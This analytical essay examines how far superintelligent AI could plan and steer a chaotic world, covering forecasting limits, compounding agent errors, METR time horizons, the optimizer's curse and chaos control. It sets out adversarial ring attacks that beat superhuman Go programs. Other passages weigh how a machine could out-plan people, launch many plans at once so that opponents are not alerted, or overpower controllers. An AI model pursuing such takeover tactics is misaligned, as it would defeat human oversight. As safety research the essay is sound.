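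Two forecasters can have equal scores without having reached the limit of predictability, because both may be making avoidable errors. Suppose the best possible forecast of an event is 60%, and that people forecast 50% while an AI forecasts 70%. Both have an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than the best possible, but the average of their forecasts is 60%. If the average of human and AI forecasts regularly scores better than either alone, neither has reached the limit.

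When two forecasters disagree, their forecasts can be used to calculate a minimum for their avoidable error without knowing the true probability. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would always give the same probability. If two forecasts based on the same information differ by d, the avoidable parts of their Brier scores must average at least d²/4. A gap of 20 percentage points therefore implies an average of at least 0.01. If the forecasters have different information, the gap instead means that each could learn something from the other.

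A plateau would be better evidence of a ceiling on accuracy. If forecasts stopped improving while developers kept adding computing power and sources and improving their models, the remaining error probably couldn't be removed using that kind of information. There was no sign of a plateau in spring 2026. Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that reasoned more won every time. With GPT-5.1, for example, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The bots' results changed little between spring and summer, but that period is too short to establish a plateau. Even a long plateau might have another cause, such as a weakness that all language models share.

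Another sign would be independent systems converging on the same remaining error and giving nearly the same probability for each question. Today's systems are not independent enough for such agreement to mean much. Metaculus could not reliably rank its ten best spring bots, but the ten best bot makers who answered its survey had all used recent versions of GPT-5. Many systems also use the same news and market prices. In July, Alexander asked two commercial systems whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. All three may be right, or they may share a mistake that nobody will discover until 2040.

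## How errors enter long plans and how they are corrected

A plan based on good forecasts can still fail if somebody makes a mistake in working it out or carrying it out. Longer plans leave more chances for such mistakes, even if the planner is very reliable.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and a single error ruins the plan. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is

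(1 − e)ⁿ ≈ exp(−en)

A machine that gets 99.9% of its steps right will complete a 1,000-step plan without error only 37% of the time. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without error, it can average only about seven errors per ten million steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to data from METR, which had given AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on the same tasks. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T), so T works like a half-life in radioactive decay. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

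In this model, the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time is only 1/69 as long as the longest it can complete half the time. Ord took the model's rough fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their own mistakes.

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted evidence for a more flexible curve:

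chance of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these estimates would mean for an agent or person who succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks.

| k | Longest task with 99% success | Success on an 80-hour task | Success on a 400-hour task |
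|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 35 minutes | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 2 minutes | 35% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 1.5 seconds | 41% | 20% |

The 1.5-second figure is hard to believe, and it shows the risk of estimating very high reliability from data on moderate reliability. METR uses another curve, which fits the data slightly better and puts the 99% limit about 20 times higher than this one. Ord concluded that the 99% limits are "deeply uncertain".

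The failure rate may also seem to fall only because the average mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Average success is then 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on 20-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall sharply, although it is constant within each task, because the agent has failed nearly all the harder tasks by the ten-hour mark. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of average success against task length can never rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

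Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a longer task. In four experiments with two AI models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions of the task shared. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to use. A machine's error rate on short tasks can therefore understate its error rate in a long plan.

### The length of task AI can complete

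METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster.

In METR's original 2025 study, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model properly. METR (2026) noted in March that none of its roughly 230 tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

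METR added longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

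The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

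Horizons are far shorter on the work that AI companies give their agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, because they have clear instructions and a computer can score the results.

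Agents also do worse when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came close, while every model a year earlier fell clearly short. Long plans in politics or business usually involve many such judgments.

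### Checking and retrying

An unreliable agent can produce reliable results if something catches its mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and a check catches every failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is about one in 1,000. Computers can check mathematical proofs almost perfectly.

An imperfect check limits reliability. Suppose a check accepts every correct result but also 10% of wrong ones. If half of 100 attempts are correct, it will accept 50 correct results and 5 wrong ones, so an accepted result has a 91% chance of being correct. Retrying until the check accepts something does not raise that figure.

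Retrying also does not help with tasks the agent cannot do. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect check of each result, it would complete only about two thirds of them. Some failures, such as a payment to the wrong person, may also be impossible to undo.

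### A million moves without an error

When no check is available, an AI system can compare several answers to the same question. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models had usually solved the puzzle with five or six discs, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

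The system, called MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, and had it make only one move per call. The model received a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which MAKER passed to the next call.

MAKER asked for at least three answers for every move and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). The error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten when answers were longer than about 700 tokens.

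Voting works because errors have to win several times. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, all wrong answers are the same, and the winner needs a lead of k votes. For every series of votes that the correct answer wins, there is a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The correct answer's series has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The probability that the vote chooses correctly is therefore

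1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is then 99.9%. Without voting, it would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰.

The table shows the lead needed for at least a 95% chance of solving the 20-disc puzzle without an error.

| Error rate of a single answer | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
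|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a 1% error rate, a plan a million times as long would need a lead of seven votes instead of four. This slow growth helps the planner, whereas in chaotic systems logarithmic growth limits how far ahead a forecaster can predict.

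MAKER solved the puzzle without error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. This shows that compounding errors don't have to limit the length of a plan. But MAKER's success depended on conditions that most plans don't meet. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps in advance and supplied the strategy, so MAKER only had to follow instructions. Each step also had one correct answer, which made matching votes easy to count.

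The steps had to be small as well. If each move is correct with probability p, all m moves in a call are correct with probability pᵐ, and long answers rarely match exactly. With a 1% error rate per move, the formula used by Meyerson and colleagues gives a total cost about 2.7 times as high for calls of 100 moves as for calls of one move, and about 23,000 times as high for calls of 1,000 moves. A planner who must write a law or choose a research direction may not know how to divide the work into such small pieces, or how to tell when two different answers are equivalent.

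### Mistakes that every copy shares

Voting fails when most of the votes contain the same mistake. Suppose that on one step in 10,000, the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong answer would win on 77% of these steps, and requiring a larger lead would raise that percentage. A million-step plan would contain about 100 such steps, so it would almost certainly fail.

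Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on each of 10,000 random moves to test for shared mistakes, and found no move it got wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, the first two answers were both wrong more often than if errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of trying to repair them removed some of these shared errors. Using several models could also help, but only if they have different weaknesses.

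Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how far AI errors vary from one attempt to the next. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a share of total error. It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance. Taking a vote across several attempts can reduce variance but not bias.

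The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of them, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence. This does not prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a model may continue for longer when its reasoning is already confused.

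Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 8 to 1.5 and variance from 2 to 1.5, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. Most of the tests also measured whether models gave correct answers, which reveals little about what goals they pursue. A chess player may choose different moves in the same position and still always be trying to win. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are also much weaker than the best models of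 late 2026.

If errors in long tasks are mostly inconsistent, that partly helps a planner, because voting can correct inconsistent errors. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers made errors more consistent. The remaining bias is more dangerous, because agreement between copies can make a wrong answer look certain.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner can also go wrong when choosing between plans, even if its estimates are right on average. The plan with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose value the planner has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the chosen plan can turn out much worse than estimated.

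Suppose a machine compares 1,000 plans. Their true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in its estimates. The estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate is about 4.6. On average, half of that is the plan's true value and half is error, so the plan is worth about 2.3.

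Comparing more plans increases the disappointment. With a million plans, the top estimate averages about 6.9, but the chosen plan is worth only about 3.4 on average. The wider search still helps, because the chosen plan's value rises from 2.3 to 3.4, but the gap between its estimated and actual value grows by the same amount. A superintelligence that searched through far more plans than people can would need to be especially wary of its highest estimates.

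Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the planner already knows about plans of that kind. If the average plan is worth 0, the corrected value is

estimate × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. In the example both are 1, so the planner should halve every estimate. The top plan is still the best choice, but the planner now correctly expects it to be worth 2.3.

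The correction can also change which plan ranks first, if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose plan A has an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 3, and plan B has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. If V is 1, the corrected values are 1 for A and 1.6 for B, so the planner should choose B.

A planner rarely knows V in advance, but it can estimate V from the spread of all the estimates if it knows how large its errors usually are. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this type of approach, known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did a similar paper a year later. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures because of an error in their simulation, but the general pattern held. The disappointment was smaller when the options' true values were further apart.

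The correction fails when the planner's model of the world is wrong in a way it has not allowed for. Suppose a flaw in the model adds 10 to the estimated value of one of the 1,000 plans. That plan will almost always rank first, with an estimate of about 10. Halving the estimate gives 5, but the plan's true value is still 0 on average. A more thorough search makes this worse because it is more likely to find the overvalued plan. The planner could test its top-ranked plan with a different model or a small trial, which might expose the flaw before it does much harm.

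### Superhuman but beatable at Go

A program that plays the board game Go can have a serious flaw of this kind and still play far better than people. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016, and KataGo is one of the strongest programs.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary program trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in the usual sense. In its most effective attack, it got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late.

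The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and beat the programs without a computer's help. Having several copies of KataGo vote on each move would probably not have fixed the problem, because every copy had the same weakness.

The flaw was hard to remove, and KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers trained it on examples of the attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-picked positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick.

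These results show that years of winning against people are poor evidence that a machine has no serious flaws, because ordinary opponents may never create the situations that expose them. The results are from 2024, so a Go program trained with the methods of late 2026 may not have the same weakness. The attackers also had an important advantage, because they could play as many practice games as they needed against a program that did not change. People facing a superintelligence might have only one attempt, against a machine that was learning from them at the same time.

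## Steering a system that cannot be predicted

Limits on prediction most constrain a planner that has to choose every action in advance. If a planner can observe the results and correct its course, it needs to forecast only as far as the next effective correction.

### The reply to the argument from chaos

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argued that a chaotic system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence", because a planner cannot improve its plans through better predictions when better predictions are impossible. Several readers replied that intelligent agents also act to bring about the outcomes they want. For example, people cannot predict next month's weather, but they have roofs and heating that work in most kinds of weather.

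This idea is about as old as computer weather forecasting. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), von Neumann's 1950 funding application for the first computer forecasts listed weather modification as a possible result. Critics of the chaos argument often quote him as saying, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* notes that the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote this line from memory of a talk, so the words may not be von Neumann's own.

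Critics also point out that the same argument would rule out human achievements such as travelling to the Moon. A defender could answer that people have already found most of the regularities that make planning possible, leaving few for a superintelligence to find. But the mathematics of chaos does not show how many regularities remain, and few people expect human progress to stop now.

This objection refutes the general claim that chaos prevents effective planning, but it does not show that a machine could steer everything. Research on the control of chaos clarifies when steering works.

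### Holding a chaotic system in place

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, used the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating cycles. If the system started exactly on one of these cycles, it would follow it forever, but the slightest error drives it away. Left alone, the system eventually passes close to each cycle. A controller can wait until the system approaches the chosen cycle, then make small adjustments to keep it there.

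The logistic map is a simple example:

x(t+1) = r x(t) [1 − x(t)]

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, and r is a setting that the controller can adjust. At r = 3.9, x varies chaotically. The simplest cycle is the fixed point at x = 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744, where x stays the same from one step to the next.

If x is a small distance d above the fixed point, the next value will be about 1.9d below it, so deviations grow 1.9-fold per step. Raising r by a small amount Δr raises the next value by about 0.19Δr. The next deviation is therefore

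−1.9d + 0.19Δr

This is zero if Δr is about 10d, so the controller should change r by about ten times the measured deviation. Suppose x is 0.001 too high. Without control, the deviation would exceed 0.1 after about eight steps. If the controller raises r from 3.9 to 3.91 for one step, the deviation falls below 0.00001.

Real measurements contain errors. If the controller's measurement is wrong by m, its correction leaves a deviation of about 1.9m. These errors do not build up, because the controller measures x again at the next step. With a measurement error of at most 0.0001, it can hold x within about 0.0002 of the fixed point for as long as it keeps measuring and correcting. A forecast that started near the fixed point with the same error would be wrong by 0.1 after about 11 steps.

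Controlling a system still takes information, but the controller can gather it over time. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved that each bit of information a controller gathers can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could remove without observing the system. If errors grow 1.9-fold per step, they add log₂ 1.9, or 0.93 bits, of uncertainty each time, so the controller needs at least that much new information at every step. A forecaster who wanted to predict 1,000 such steps would need all 926 bits at the start, and would have to measure x to about 279 extra decimal places to get them.

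One drawback of the method is that the controller may have to wait a long time before it can start. If it can change r by only 0.01, x must first come within about 0.001 of the fixed point. If x visited every part of its range equally often, this would take about 500 steps on average. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues report in *The control of chaos* (2000) that nudging a system towards the right region can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude.

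Small adjustments can also hold the system only at certain values. They can hold x at 0.744, but holding it at 0.3 would require lowering r all the way to 1.43. Ott and colleagues still saw chaos as an advantage, because a controller can choose among many cycles and switch between them with small adjustments. A system that already repeats a stable cycle would barely respond to such small changes.

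The method also works outside computer models. In 1990, experimenters used it on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a metal strip whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field. They held the chaotic ribbon in a cycle that repeated every step or one that repeated every two steps, and switched between these cycles at will. They did not need equations for the ribbon's motion, because the corrections a system needs can be worked out by observing it. Boccaletti and colleagues list later successes with lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit heart.

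### Speed, leverage and continued contact

A controller has to respond before errors grow too large. In *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, Claussen and Schuster give a limit for a controller that reacts to old measurements as if they were current. If the measurements are n steps old, it can control a system only if errors grow by a factor of less than 1 + 1/n per step.

| Age of the information | Error growth per step must be below |
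|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.00 |
| 2 steps | 1.50 |
| 3 steps | 1.33 |
| 10 steps | 1.10 |

In the logistic example, where errors grow 1.9-fold, this kind of control works with information one step old but fails with information two steps old.

A better controller stores its recent corrections and uses them to calculate where the system should be now. Similarly, in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) calculated each correction at least one cycle in advance for systems that move too fast for the controller. But measurement errors still grow during the delay. In the logistic example, the remaining deviation is 6.9 times the measurement error after a two-step delay and more than 1,000 times the measurement error after a ten-step delay.

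To steer a system, a controller has to predict what will happen only until the controller's next correction takes effect. One participant in the debate objected that no agent can control more than it can predict, which is true over that interval. A faster controller needs a shorter forecast, so speed can partly replace intelligence. Fusion experiments, for example, use fast but fairly simple controllers to confine a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

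The controller's model does not have to be very accurate. In the logistic example, the best response is to change r by about ten times the deviation, but any multiple between about 4.7 and 15.2 will bring a small deviation back towards zero. A controller could therefore make a correction 50% too large or too small and still succeed.

A controller also needs enough leverage, meaning the power to change the system. In theory, an arbitrarily weak push can steer a chaotic system, but only if the controller knows the system's state precisely enough. The effects of a push and of an error in the measured state grow at about the same rate, so the controller cannot predict what a push much smaller than the error will do.

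Research on weather control is still at an early stage, and none of the experiments described here involved real weather. ThatsMaths describes a toy model in which two Japanese scientists used tiny nudges to keep the flow in one of two patterns. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) added seasons and random noise to another simple model and tried to prevent dangerous extremes. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) tested changes to the water vapour near the surface in a simulated storm. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues called the control of patterns spread across space, as in turbulent fluids, an open question.

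An agent with more control over the system might be able to remove the chaos. If it lowers r from 3.9 to 2, x settles at 0.5 from any start strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent needs to make no further corrections. A rapid, steady vibration can also hold a double pendulum upright without anyone observing it.

If the underlying system remains chaotic, the controller has to keep acting on it. Touchette and Lloyd switched control on at step 50 of a simulation and off at step 150, and the instability returned at once. *Controlling a leaky tap* reports the same result for a simulated dripping tap. The controller took about 150 drops to make the drips regular, but they became chaotic again as soon as it stopped.

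Noise can also interrupt control. In simulations by Ott and colleagues, random disturbances occasionally threw the system off its cycle, and the controller had to wait for the system to return. The wait may not matter in a laboratory, but a machine that lost control of a power grid or a political crisis might not be able to regain it.

### When others push back

Other agents can make steering much harder. Suppose a rival can also change r, without warning, by up to 0.01 at each step. One such change can move x by 0.0019, and the controller then has to change r by 0.019 to bring x back. The controller therefore needs a range of changes about 1.9 times as large as the rival's. A rival with a smaller range than the controller could still make it lose control of x, and random changes to r would eventually be enough.

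One reader who joined the debate pointed out that simple controllers can also resist a much more intelligent agent if they respond faster. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room without information about who opened the window. Anyone who wants to stop that correction has to overpower the thermostat, disable it or give it a false reading. The more intelligent agent's opponents can also randomise their choices, which makes their next move harder to prepare for.

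### Acting without a long forecast

Besides using feedback control, an agent can act under uncertainty by avoiding the unpredictable parts of the world, as skilled pinball players do. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. Catching the ball stops its motion, so errors from one shot do not carry over to the next. One critic claimed that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

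A planner can also prepare for several outcomes at once. If a town has a 1% chance of flooding each year, it has about a 39% chance of at least one flood in 50 years. Nobody can say which year a flood will come, but people can reduce the damage without knowing the year if they build houses on higher ground.

Keeping options open has a similar benefit. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, modelled a decision-maker who receives new forecasts each period and can then adjust at a cost. They found that short-range forecasts can matter much more than long-range ones, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. The American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), contrasts this with a farmer who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it later.

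Suppose a city can build a high sea wall now for $100 million, or a low one for $60 million that it can raise later for $50 million. If there is a 30% chance that it will need the high wall, the flexible plan costs 60 + 0.3 × 50 = $75 million on average. The city can follow this plan without forecasting the sea level in 50 years, as long as it has enough warning to raise the wall in time. If raising the wall later cost $150 million, the flexible plan would cost $105 million on average, and the city should build the high wall now.

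Tests can replace forecasts too. In 2020, scientists designed an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 in about two days, but testing and approval took most of a year. A superintelligence might design a vaccine faster and need fewer trials, but trials can still miss side effects. A trial of 100 people has a 99% chance of including at least one person with a side effect that affects 1 in 20, but only a 1% chance if the side effect affects 1 in 10,000. Even a large trial must run for ten years to reveal harm that takes ten years to appear.

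*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, an online essay, argues that practical skill comes mostly from trying things and failing. In discussion, its author said that a superintelligence attempting something radically new would have no existing knowledge to help it, and might kill people by accident. A reader replied that existing data probably contain much practical knowledge that nobody has yet extracted. Both could be right, since a machine that made better use of old data would need fewer failures but would still have to experiment.

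The same reader suggested that a machine could try 100 plans at once when only one has to succeed. As with a persuasive message sent to many people, the machine would not need to know in advance which attempt would work. Launching the plans together also prevents an early failure from alerting opponents to the rest. But the plans will all fail if they depend on the same false assumption. The strategy also suits only goals for which failures are tolerable. A machine can test 100 drug candidates in separate dishes, but it cannot run 100 independent experiments on the Earth's climate.

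### Plans that correction can and cannot save

These methods work best for plans with many stages, visible results and mistakes that the planner can repair. Examples include running a research programme, building a company and gradually gaining political influence. A machine can begin such a plan without knowing how it will complete the later stages.

Suppose a plan has 100 stages, each with an independent 10% chance of going wrong. Without repairs, its chance of success is about 0.003%. If the planner notices and repairs 99% of the failures, the chance rises to about 90%. But if five of the stages are beyond its observation or control, and it cannot repair failures there, the chance falls to about 54%.

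In the tone-of-voice story, every stage after the first is like this. Feedback cannot rescue such a plan, and the AI could not learn exactly what this chain of people will do from any amount of practice in other conversations. A machine that could keep talking to the listener, or recruit other people when the first attempt failed, would be much more likely to reach the same goal, but it would no longer be relying on a single remark.

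## How much advantage over humans would remain

A planner that can correct its course does not need perfect foresight to be dangerous, as long as it plans much better than the people who might stop it. Most arguments about catastrophic risk from AI therefore depend on how much better machines would plan than people, and only indirectly on how far either falls short of perfection.

### A machine strategist against people with AI tools

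In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argued that AI's advantage over humans would be small in long-range strategy, where it matters most. They accepted that AI would surpass people in many technical and creative fields. They also accepted that somebody might build a system able to pursue goals over years, but they expected its opponents to have AI too.

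Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A goal is long-term if it involves many people and planning over long periods, so that nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until it has been tried. They imagined two competing companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The second company would have a large advantage only if AI were much better than people at long-term strategy.

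They doubted that it would be, because extra intelligence adds nothing beyond the prediction horizon. They cited Tetlock's advice that forecasters work on questions that are neither answerable by a rule of thumb nor hopelessly uncertain.

This reasoning is sound, but the gap can widen before it closes. The table shows what happens if human forecasts lose half their skill every two years and a machine's forecasts lose half every four.

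| Years ahead | People's skill | Machine's skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With these figures, the machine's advantage is greatest four years ahead. Barak and Edelman's argument is reassuring only about plans that reach well beyond four years, and a machine could choose shorter ones. A reader of their essay similarly objected that a machine needs to find only one kind of long-range strategy at which it is much better than people.

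It is also unclear how long people working with AI tools would stay competitive. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman recall that teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero appeared and programs became much stronger, presumably because the person no longer contributed anything. *AI is not normal technology* also draws a parallel between the history of chess and how Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments may age. A human chief executive, unlike a human chess partner, contributes things such as legal authority and other people's trust, but may also slow down every decision.

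### What the Swedish scores show

Barak and Edelman argued that strategy depends less on intelligence. As evidence, they used a comparison by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men's army entrance test scores across occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
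| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of the largest companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Their average score was 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 80th percentile. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would have expected leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

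The table also contains evidence against their interpretation. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, even though running a larger company involves more people and probably longer plans. The division of jobs is questionable too. Another reader pointed out that mathematicians can work on one programme for many years, while many companies focus on the next quarter's results.

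AI Impacts made the more basic objection that although long-range decisions may rely on rules of thumb, finding good rules and knowing when to use them is hard. The benefit of each extra bit of intelligence declines over longer periods, but it can do so without disappearing. Companies that have to trade intelligence off against other qualities, such as charisma, will often choose leaders who are not exceptionally intelligent, even if intelligence helps.

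A rough calculation shows how much intelligence could count under this explanation. Suppose companies choose the best person in a thousand by some overall measure of suitability. The people chosen would average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on that measure. If they average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on the test, the correlation between the two is 0.85/3.4, or about 0.25. This modest correlation describes how companies choose leaders, which may differ from what makes leaders succeed.

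A machine might also surpass people in the other qualities, including persuasion. Barak and Edelman doubted this, comparing persuasion to getting a child to give up a toy, where being much more intelligent helps surprisingly little. But unlike the child, who has no need to listen, voters, investors and employees regularly have to decide whom to believe.

The Swedish data also cover only the range of human ability, so they cannot show what would happen if a leader could read every document in a company each morning. AI Impacts concluded that the argument gives a reason to expect a smaller gap than one might have thought, but no reason to expect one close to zero.

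### Longer tasks since 2022

Barak and Edelman also gave a technical reason to expect AI to struggle with long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. If the reward comes only at the end, and each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.7% of 500-action attempts will reach the reward. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but an agent in the real world usually can't. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings.

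That obstacle has proved weaker than it looked, since AI agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a person about a week. But this progress does not refute the main argument, because Barak and Edelman accepted that long-term AI might be possible, and a week of programming is still a short-term task in their sense if a computer can test the result.

Progress on open-ended tasks is less clear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. AI has recently matched skilled human forecasters, which is better evidence about strategy, but most of those forecasts reached only weeks or months ahead.

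### What intelligence needs to work with

Chaos is only one reason why extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a broader account in 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, compared intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are of little use without planes. He listed five things that could hold back even a very intelligent machine:

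- The outside world has its own speed, so experiments take time.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complex to untangle.
- People and their institutions impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on the speed of travel and the energy that computing requires.

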